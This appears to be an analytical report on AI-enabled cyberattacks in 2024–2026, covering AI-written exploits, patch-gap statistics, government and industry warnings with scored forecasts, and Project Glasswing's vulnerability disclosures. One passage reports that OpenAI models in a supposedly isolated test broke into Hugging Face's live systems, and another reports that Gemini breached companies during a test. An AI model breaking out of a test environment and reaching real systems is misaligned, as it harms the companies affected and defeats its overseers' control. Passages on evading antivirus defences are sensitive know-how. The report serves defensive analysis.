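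Google's analysts observed that such tools can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics when something fails. The tools are fast but leave traces that make them easier to catch. Similarly, models in the AgentCyberRange tests set off decoys in defended networks. Good monitoring helps against these attacks for now, although Google expects them to become stealthier.

### AI-written exploits

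Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the growing use of AI in attacks. Its main discovery was a zero-day exploit that Google believed a criminal group had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The group planned to use it against many targets at once. Google told the tool's maker, which fixed the flaw.

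Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company's discovery may have prevented the attack, but the attack might have failed anyway. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with it, and both explanations could be true.

Google also thought it unlikely that the criminals had used Claude Mythos, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*. If Google was right, they used a model that was easier to get. In that case, restricting Mythos Preview could not have stopped this attack, and how long open-weight models took to match Mythos Preview made no difference to it.

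The closest match to the patch-gap experiments came in November. Google's analysts had found an unprotected server running exploit_agent, a system of AI agents. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. Markovic reports that Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop".

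The server also held data stolen from victims, many of which appeared to be French websites in media, entertainment and education. The agents' exploits may not have obtained this data, because the server also held more traditional tools, including scripts for guessing passwords. A comment in one file described exploit_agent as a "pilot". It was connected to both frontier models and locally run models, so defenders can't tell how much it depended on either.

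According to Markovic, many public exploits written by language models do not work, despite their authors' claims. A count of published exploits is therefore a poor measure of what attackers can do. Each failed exploit can also waste a security team's time.

### A break-in without a criminal

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows that performance in tests can carry over to a working company's network, which counters one of the main objections to tests, that models succeed only in networks built for testing. A single case can't provide a success rate. Because the incident was not deliberate misuse, it also doesn't belong in statistics on AI-enabled crime or show which attackers have this ability.

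In a similar case, Google said in September that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test, according to The Record.

Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after safeguards stopped leading US models from helping with the investigation. A security team that plans to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand that its model will analyse a real attack.

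### Are attackers exploiting flaws faster?

Mandiant has tracked how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its patch comes out. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) compiles the figures, which include only flaws that attackers exploited. A negative number means the attack came before the patch.

| Period | Days from patch to first attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
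| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

Fifty-eight days of the 70-day fall came by 2023, before AI models could write reliable exploits, so AI can't be the main explanation. But it may be one reason exploitation has continued to speed up.

Patching quickly can help even when the median is negative. Suppose attackers first exploit three flaws 30, 15 and 7 days before the patch is released, and two others 2 and 10 days after. The median is −7 days, but a team that patches within a day of release does so before the first attacks on the last two flaws. It also protects itself against later attacks on the other three.

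Newer figures point in the same direction but are hard to compare, because companies measure the time between different events. According to *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026), the security firm Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026. *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) reports that Microsoft found a median of less than 24 hours from discovery of a flaw to its "weaponization". A flaw can be weaponized some time before anyone exploits it, so Microsoft's shorter figure does not contradict Rapid7's.

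On 10 June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cut the deadline for mandatory patching of the highest-risk flaws to three days, citing AI as one reason. Even three days can be too slow. Sophos reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, which controls mobile devices' access to company systems, within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration of it.

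Attackers are also exploiting more flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes measurable changes in the pace of discovery and exploitation to AI. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by roughly two thirds, from about 11 to about 18. But monthly disclosures more than doubled over the same eight months, from 5,045 to 10,740, so attackers also had far more published flaws to choose from.

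Defensive research can add to this supply. An AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust, which disclosed it in early 2026. Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days and five more within a week. AI found the flaw, but the attackers may have written their exploits by hand.

The evidence on zero-days is mixed. Google's analysts concluded that rapid attacks on high-risk flaws, rather than a surge in new zero-days, had driven the increase in 2026. Yet they also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. If zero-days appeared independently at the 2025 rate, 22 in a month would be extremely unlikely. But they often aren't independent, because one group may use several in a single campaign. Defenders would need a few more months of data to know whether a trend began in August.

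### Why old methods still work

Sceptics accept that attackers use AI but doubt that it has changed their methods much. CSIS cites a CrowdStrike figure showing that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025, and notes that most used existing methods. CrowdStrike counts attacks by groups that use AI, so the figure may include attacks in which AI played no part.

Attackers often don't need new exploits. According to CSIS, 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and many attackers logged in with stolen passwords. Writing malware was nonetheless one of the most common uses of AI among Anthropic's banned accounts. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argues that criminals want easy money and won't do extra work unless they have to. As long as flaws that are several years old still let them in, they have little reason to pay for a model to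 find new ones.

In mid-September, two weeks before Google published its figure for August, Sanabria wrote that he had seen no increase in zero-day use. He also thought a cost of tens of thousands of dollars might discourage attackers, at least until open-weight models could reliably complete an attack on their own. That deterrent has since weakened, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on AISI's ranges cost about $42 each, excluding the cost of failed attempts.

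Estimates of how many attackers use AI vary widely. Townsend reports that Rapid7 saw AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that, according to Google's researchers, every attacker probably uses it in some way. An attacker who asks a chatbot to translate an email is using AI, but an investigator is unlikely to find out. If Rapid7 recognised AI in only one of every four incidents that involved it, the true share would be 32%.

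Familiar methods can also do much more damage when AI makes them faster or more convincing. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing emails as on traditional ones. Sophos describes an attacker who used commercial AI tools to compromise more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries within five weeks.

CSIS expects moderately skilled groups to benefit most from AI. They know enough to correct a model's mistakes but used to lack the staff to attack many targets at once. For most organisations, the sceptical view and the test results lead to much the same advice, which is to patch known flaws, protect passwords and limit what one compromised account can reach. The disagreement matters more to organisations deciding whether to pay for defences against new exploits.

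### How long abilities took to reach attacks

The table compares three abilities by the dates on which testers and investigators published their findings.

| Ability | Result in tests | Report of a real attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out most of a network intrusion | First complete run of AISI's simulated network, April 2026 | Spying campaign, November 2025 | Attack came 5 months earlier |
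| Writing a zero-day exploit | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Criminal group, May 2026 | 1 month |
| Turning patches into exploits | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | exploit_agent, November 2026 | 7 months |

Averaging these delays would be meaningless. In the first case, humans supplied what the model lacked. In the second case, the criminals probably used a different model and attacked an easier target than the browsers and operating systems in Anthropic's tests. University researchers had also used AI to find zero-days in 2025, and counting from those results would make the delay about a year.

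The third case looks most like a warning that came in time. Google observed exploit_agent sometime in the quarter before its report, so the true delay was probably between four and seven months. That happens to match AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, but exploit_agent also used frontier models, and it targeted web applications rather than browsers. One case is not enough to establish a typical delay.

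Test results match records of real attacks most closely for known flaws. Both show that AI can quickly turn public information about a flaw into an exploit, and attackers seem to find this more useful than searching for zero-days. A team that shortened its patching deadline because of the test results was preparing for a kind of attack that did increase.

Records of real attacks conflict on whether a model needs to work autonomously to be useful to attackers. Most published tests measure what a model can do alone, but a human attacker can step in when it gets stuck. Real attackers can also choose weak targets, while testers keep making their cyber ranges harder so they can distinguish the best models. A model that fails the newest range may still be good enough to break into thousands of poorly protected companies.

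Evaluators have also tested evasion too little, as Google DeepMind's researchers warned in 2025. AISI's ranges focus on moving through a network, but only 6.5% of the banned accounts used Claude for that, while 84.4% used Claude to avoid or disable defences. AISI's Doing Life range includes antivirus software, so it comes closer to testing what these attackers wanted. A more direct test, based on the ransomware operator that Sophos caught, would give a model a piece of malware and measure how many of several common security products it can get the malware past, and how quickly.

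## Warnings issued to defenders and how they turned out

Few security teams read evaluation reports, and most learn about a new AI ability from a warning by their government, a regulator or an AI company. These organizations issued more than a dozen warnings about AI and cyberattacks between January 2024 and December 2026, and many are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Forecasts made before Mythos Preview

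On 24 January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the next two years, which have now passed. The forecast drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and published research, and cited no tests of particular models. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more numerous and more damaging, mostly by improving familiar methods.

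NCSC also rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. It expected novices to gain most from better phishing, and AI to give all three groups little or no help in moving through a victim's network. Later evidence fits both judgements. People clicked on AI-written phishing emails far more often, and few of the accounts Anthropic banned had used Claude to move between machines. NCSC also thought it highly likely that only attackers with money, good data and expertise in AI would make sophisticated use of it. But a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies with two commercial AI products, which suggests that the barrier was lower.

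The NCSC published its next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. It uses a yardstick shared by British intelligence analysts, which gives each phrase a range of probabilities. "Almost certain" means about 95% or more, "highly likely" about 80 to 90%, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, and "unlikely" about 25 to 35%. These ranges let readers check the forecast more exactly than most warnings.

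NCSC was almost certain that by 2027 AI would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws in systems that their owners had not updated, and this has happened. Google discovered the clearest example, exploit_agent, a system of AI agents that turned patches for web applications into attacks.

NCSC also thought that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would still need to be involved. This judgement looks weaker now. Models have carried out whole attacks in tests since April 2026, and in July OpenAI's models broke into a real company without any attacker directing them. But in the best documented deliberate attacks, people still chose the targets and made the main decisions. Whether NCSC was right depends on whether "attacks" includes tests and accidents, and on whether "to 2027" means the start or the end of that year. Even a clear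 case would not prove the forecast bad, because NCSC uses "unlikely" for events with about a three in ten chance of happening.

OpenAI based its own notice, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025), on tests of its models. It reported that success on capture-the-flag puzzles had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company said it would therefore plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level of its safety framework, meaning that the model could write working zero-day exploits for remote attacks on well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. OpenAI gave no date range and asked little of defenders. It mainly described what it would offer them, including a code-scanning tool and a programme to give vetted users more capable models.

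OpenAI's concern was justified, although a statement about what a model "could" do is almost impossible to prove wrong. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, OpenAI models reached Hugging Face's live systems in July 2026, about seven months after the notice, having obtained credentials and found a previously unknown flaw on the way. They were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. Their behaviour was close to the company's description of "High".

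NCSC's call to prepare, issued on 30 March 2026, included the most detailed test results up to that point. Over 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model at the start of that period, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model had completed the whole attack. The models did poorly at reverse engineering and at managing several processes at once, and NCSC noted that their attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

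NCSC also worked with AISI on advice about using AI for defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The fact that no model had finished the attack could reassure defenders for only about two weeks, until AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed one.

### The warnings of April 2026

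When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it predicted, without giving a date, that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who were not committed to using them safely. Anthropic based this on the thousands of serious flaws the model had found within a few weeks. Its main request was for organisations with early access to find and fix flaws in their own software and share what they learned. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

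Eight days later, two British ministers wrote to business leaders. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, relied on AISI's tests and told companies to plan for AI capabilities to increase rapidly "over the next year". They asked for three things:

1. Discuss cyber risk at the next board meeting and regularly afterwards, and rehearse the response to a serious incident.
2. Get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that covers basic protections.
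3. Follow NCSC's advice and join its free Early Warning service, which tells organisations about potential attacks on them.

The ministers wrote that capabilities were doubling every four months, but AISI's published estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, doubling every four months gives eightfold growth, while doubling every 4.7 months gives slightly less than sixfold. The difference would not change the advice, but a company using the letter to schedule a long project would have assumed a faster trend than AISI had measured.

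The message changed again as it passed to other organisations. The following week, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services, describing Mythos Preview as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than earlier models. The ministers, describing the same evaluation, had called the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence". AISI itself had called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, with the largest gains in multi-step attacks.

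The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* reports that the security technologist Bruce Schneier cautioned against overstating the immediate threat and pointed out that similar warnings had accompanied earlier AI tools. He still thought the steady spread of hacking abilities was a reason for organisations to reassess their defences. Events supported both parts of his view. Almost five months passed before an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so most criminals could not use such an ability straight away, but the spread was fast enough to matter to anyone who patched slowly.

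### What banks heard in private

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the country's largest banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos Preview and similar models and were taking precautions. Those invited included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs.

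The meeting gave the banks little or no head start, because the public heard about the model the same day. Anthropic's partners included JPMorgan Chase, and some of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic had also been talking to US officials before the announcement, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell considered the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". If so, officials could have briefed the banks earlier.

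Other financial authorities followed. The Bank of Canada met major banks and financial firms on 10 April. In May the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) wrote that British regulators were planning to brief leading banks, insurers and exchanges. Outsiders can't check the accuracy of such private warnings. Bloomberg's account of the Washington meeting relies on anonymous sources and gives the meeting's purpose but no testable forecast.

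### Anthropic's 6-to-12-month forecast

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier "not long" with a specific range, saying it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. It warned that cyberattacks could become much more frequent and less predictable if those companies released the models without safeguards. Anthropic urged defenders to adapt and pointed them to a product that scans code with its publicly available models. It also offered trusted security teams the tools it had built for its partners.

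The range runs from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027, so it has only just begun. OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot already have models at or near the level of Mythos Preview on some tests. Whether three companies count as "many" is a matter of opinion. Anthropic did not say which test scores make a model Mythos-class, so a company's model could qualify on network attacks but not on exploits.

The forecast also doesn't predict when the first such model will be available without effective safeguards, which most defenders need to know because attackers need only one. The weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, were due for release at the end of August, less than three months after the forecast.

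The forecast was a useful sign that the problem was close, but its earliest date, 2 December, was not a safe deadline. A security team that needed four months to speed up its patching and aimed for that date would have started on 2 August and been exposed to attackers using GLM-5.3 for about three months. If the same team had started on 7 April, when Anthropic gave no date, it would have finished about three weeks before GLM-5.3's weights were due.

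### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026, the leaders of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

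The agencies asked organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported old software, tighten access controls, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They also advised defenders to use AI themselves. But they cited no test results, and CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that they did not refer to classified evidence either.

Journalists disagreed about what would happen within months.

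| Report | What the reader should expect within months | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberScoop | Advanced hacking abilities become available to the public | True since August, if GLM-5.3 counts |
| Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) | Attackers could use powerful AI models | Already true in 2025 |
| CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* | Models outsmart prevailing security knowledge | Unclear, because nobody has defined it |
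| Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now'* | Models specialised for cyberattacks arrive | Doubtful, because the leading models are general-purpose |

A security manager could have read any one of these reports and believed they knew what the agencies had predicted. The agencies' advice makes sense under all four interpretations, so the confusion probably did little harm, except to anyone timing an expensive temporary measure.

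On 27 August, more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the largest group to sign any of these warnings. The letter predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. The signatories cited no measurements, though Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* notes that the letter followed a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure. In one of these, on US water systems, the attackers apparently used an exploitation script written by AI.

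The signatories asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses with the urgency of a live incident. Where patching would interrupt an essential service, they asked organisations to protect the system in another way and check that the protection works. They also asked security companies to keep testing their products against the best models, governments to pay for help for hospitals and water utilities, and AI companies to provide access, money and training. Axios points out that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. The letter came out only days before GLM-5.3's weights were due, so it gave defenders almost no notice of that model.

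### Warnings since September

Later warnings came mostly from NCSC. On 21 September its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon concluded AI-enabled attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up.

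In the autumn, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extended the centre's projections to 2028. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would make hostile groups faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger scale, but unlikely that it would fundamentally change their goals.

In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* set a clearer time limit, warning that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It calls for urgent investment to correct weaknesses left by "tech on the cheap". To judge this warning in November 2028, NCSC will have to decide how much of an attack AI must carry out for it to be "AI-powered", and whether a failed attempt counts. Under a loose definition, such attacks have already happened abroad, since the AI-run spying campaign of 2025 reached critical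 infrastructure organisations in several countries.

NCSC responded much faster after two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December, the same day as AISI's results. NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk and, as KBY Technologies reports, described the result as "a significant step up in cyber capability". The Five Eyes agencies had taken 11 weeks to respond jointly to Mythos Preview. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, an 11-week delay uses up between a third and two thirds of the time defenders have.

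### How the predictions score

The table scores the main predictions as of December 2026. It leaves out the private briefings and also the warning of 1 December, which is too recent to score.

| Warning | Prediction | Due | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI makes attacks more numerous and damaging | January 2026 | Partly true: AI helped attackers, but its share of any increase is unclear |
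| NCSC, May 2025 | AI makes attackers better at exploiting known flaws | 2027 | Come true |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely | 2027 | Not yet due, but in doubt |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | New models could reach "High" | No date | Come true by July 2026 |
| NCSC, March 2026 | Models get further through simulated attacks (implied) | No date | Come true in April 2026 |
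| Anthropic, April 2026 | Abilities like those of Mythos Preview spread | "Not long" | Come true in August 2026 |
| Kendall and Jarvis, April 2026 | Model capabilities increase rapidly | April 2027 | Come true early |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Many other companies have Mythos-class models | 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June 2026 | AI transforms attack and defence | "Months" | Too vague to score |
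| OpenAI and over 100 others, August 2026 | Attacks become far more widespread and sophisticated | "Coming months" | Too vague to score |
| NCSC, September 2026 | AI-enabled attacks grow | No date | Too vague to score |
| NCSC, November 2026 | AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure | November 2028 | Not yet due |

Four of the five predictions that came true were about what models can do. Such predictions are easier to check than predictions about attacks, because anyone with access to a model can test it, but nobody has a complete count of attacks. All three predictions that are too vague to score are at least partly about attacks.

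Some of the correct predictions were easy to make. Capabilities have increased rapidly in every recent year, so anyone could have made the ministers' prediction by assuming the trend would continue. Anthropic took a larger risk in April when it correctly predicted that other developers would soon match a model well ahead of the rest.

The table contains no clear false alarm, but this is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because some predictions gave neither a date nor a threshold and so couldn't be proved wrong. When predictions were specific enough to be wrong, the danger tended to arrive earlier than the forecasters expected.

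### Why "in the coming months" is hard to score

The prediction in the August letter sounds specific, but "the coming months" has no clear end date. One reader might take it to end in November 2026, while another might wait until July 2027. AISI used the same phrase in May about risks that British organisations would have to deal with. Seven months later, there is still no agreed point at which anyone could say that AISI had been wrong.

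The term "AI-enabled" is just as difficult. Rapid7 puts AI in 8% of incidents, while Google's researchers think every attacker probably uses it. If Google's researchers are right, the AI-enabled share of attacks can't rise any further.

Better detection could also look like an increase in AI-assisted attacks. If investigators now recognise AI in a quarter of the incidents that involve it and learn to recognise it in half, Rapid7's figure would rise from 8% to 16% without any change in what attackers do.

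Finally, the signatories did not say how large an increase would count as "far more" or what they were comparing it with, and "sophisticated" has no unit of measurement. The letter suggests some measures of successful defence, such as how many organisations have protection and how quickly they contain attacks, but gives no starting figures for them.

Such vague wording is understandable, because more than 100 organisations are unlikely to agree on a number, and a company doesn't need one to decide to install updates. But it prevents readers from learning which forecasters to trust, and they will need to know that when following the next warning would be expensive.

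### A version that could be scored

The signatories could have written this on 27 August:

> We think there is a 70% chance that the share of incidents in which Rapid7 finds AI will at least double between the third quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. We also think there is a 60% chance that, by Google's count, attackers will exploit at least 50% more flaws per month from October 2026 to March 2027 than from January to August 2026. Organisations that take more than a week to install critical patches should shorten that time by the end of October.

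The probabilities are only examples. Both companies published the starting figures later, so the forecasters did not need to know them. The first threshold is 16%, based on Rapid7's 8%, and the second is about 26 exploited flaws a month, based on Google's count of 141 in eight months.

Rapid7's share could rise merely because investigators get better at recognising AI. Google's count doesn't depend on recognising AI, but it could rise because researchers publish more flaws. If both pass their thresholds, it will be fairly likely that attacks have become more widespread and that AI is part of the reason. If only one does, the forecasters will have to explain why. The rewritten warning leaves out "sophisticated", which would need its own measure, such as the number of incidents in which AI agents moved between machines without human instructions.

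Stating a probability also makes it possible to compare forecasters over time. A common method is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but an organisation that published twenty such forecasts and averaged well below 0.25 would have given defenders good reason to listen to the next one.

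### When a warning prevents what it predicts

In September, Martin reported that software makers had released patches at record rates since the Five Eyes statement, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The warning may have worked. If companies patch because someone predicts attacks, the attacks may fail or never happen, and the prediction will look wrong.

This explanation is weak in the Five Eyes case. The record was for patches released, not installed, and software makers had another reason to release so many, because AI tools were finding more flaws. Attackers may also have been slow to adopt the new models, or investigators may have missed some of their activity. If a forecaster can claim to be right when attacks rise and claim the warning worked when they don't, no evidence could count against the forecast.

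Scoring the prediction about models separately from the prediction about attacks solves part of the problem. A hospital that patches its computers does not change whether GLM-5.3 can write an exploit. Defenders' responses therefore do not affect whether Anthropic's forecast that other companies will have Mythos-class models comes true, although export controls or a delayed release could.

A forecaster can also attach a condition. In May 2025 NCSC saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if security measures lagged behind or did not change. If defenders improve their security in time, the forecast should count as neither right nor wrong. Some organisations will improve and others will not, so NCSC would have to check the forecast separately for each group.

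Comparing such groups can also give a rough estimate of how much harm a warning prevented. Suppose 1,000 companies patch faster after a warning and another 1,000 do nothing.

| | Break-ins in the year before | Break-ins in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that patched faster | 10 | 12 |
| Companies that did nothing | 20 | 40 |

Break-ins doubled among the companies that did nothing. If they had also doubled among the companies that patched faster, that group would have had 20 instead of 12, so faster patching may have prevented eight. The difference between the two groups in the second year, 28 break-ins, overstates the effect because the companies that acted were already safer before the warning. Eight may also be too high, because companies that patch faster may have improved other defences at the same time, and attackers who failed against them may have moved on to the companies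 that did nothing, raising that group's total.

Attempted attacks are a better check on the original prediction than successful break-ins, because good defences prevent break-ins more than they deter attempts. Researchers can count attempts using decoy systems that look vulnerable and are open to the internet. If attacks on the decoys triple while successful break-ins stay level, the warning was probably right and the defences probably held. If neither has risen by the forecast date, the forecaster should count the warning as a miss, even if many companies patched their systems in the meantime.

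## What defenders did with early access and notice

Defenders gain from a warning only if they use the time it gives them. In April 2026, Anthropic let about fifty organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, almost five months before attackers could download anything close to it. The organisations found flaws much faster than before, but fixing them took longer. Most of the flaws that outsiders can count were still unpatched in November.

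### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named 11 partners when it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs and test their own networks. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned where they could.

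Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic therefore committed up to 25 times as much to running the model as to groups that help volunteers deal with its findings, although partners could also use their credits to write patches.

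On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, because an intruder who broke into a partner might be able to use the model too. The new partners had at most 87 days before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, compared with 143 for the original partners.

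By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into its next release, which suggests that at least some partners were also fixing flaws quickly.

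### From found to fixed

Outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners fixed. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without announcing which flaws the model found, as Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026). But Anthropic itself also searched open-source software, and it publishes a count for each stage of that work. The table shows those counts as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

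| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked it to, so the reported flaws are not a subset of the confirmed ones. The other 1,862 reports came through the reviewing firms, which leaves more than 4,000 confirmed findings that had not reached a maintainer by that route. Some of these are duplicates or bugs that maintainers already knew about. Anthropic says that many others are real and that it lacks the capacity to report them.

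The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total and prioritized the most serious. The rest could contain many more false alarms. The firms also count a bug as real even if its maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code.

Patching has been slow since the spring. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May, 97 of them patched. Over the next 164 days, reports grew by about 150 a week and patches by about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. The true backlog is smaller because some reports are wrong or describe flaws that aren't worth fixing.

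The security firm VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes, 217, and calls this a "staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen traced the difference to Anthropic's public ledger, where 217 entries have the status "fixed". The 629 figure covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. It is the better measure, but even by that count only about one in eight reported flaws has a patch.

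Glasswing may not deserve credit for all 629. In June, VulnCheck found several entries where the patch seemed older than Anthropic's report. Similarly, another firm, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) now defines a patched flaw as one whose fix arrived after Anthropic's report, but someone else could still have prompted that fix.

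In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Some of the secrecy is justified. By convention, researchers withhold details for 90 days while the developer fixes a flaw, and if a patch comes sooner, they wait about another 45 days so that users can install it. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that nobody changed the description. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the finding is correct, though, so Schneier had to take Anthropic's totals on trust. His complaint about patches still largely held five months later.

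### Why fixing fell behind

A model can find thousands of possible bugs in parallel, but people must handle most of them one at a time. The first delay is triage, in which a reviewer reproduces the bug, judges its severity and writes a usable report for the maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes this human work as the company's bottleneck. The company's new service, OSS Scanner, avoids the delay by sending reports to volunteer-run projects that opt in as soon as the model has written them.

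This moves the checking to the maintainers, who may have even less time. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner, accepted six as minor flaws and not yet decided on nine. If each report took three hours to check, all 34 would take about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's working time. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products alongside such criticism, but Anthropic also recognises the problem. Its *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

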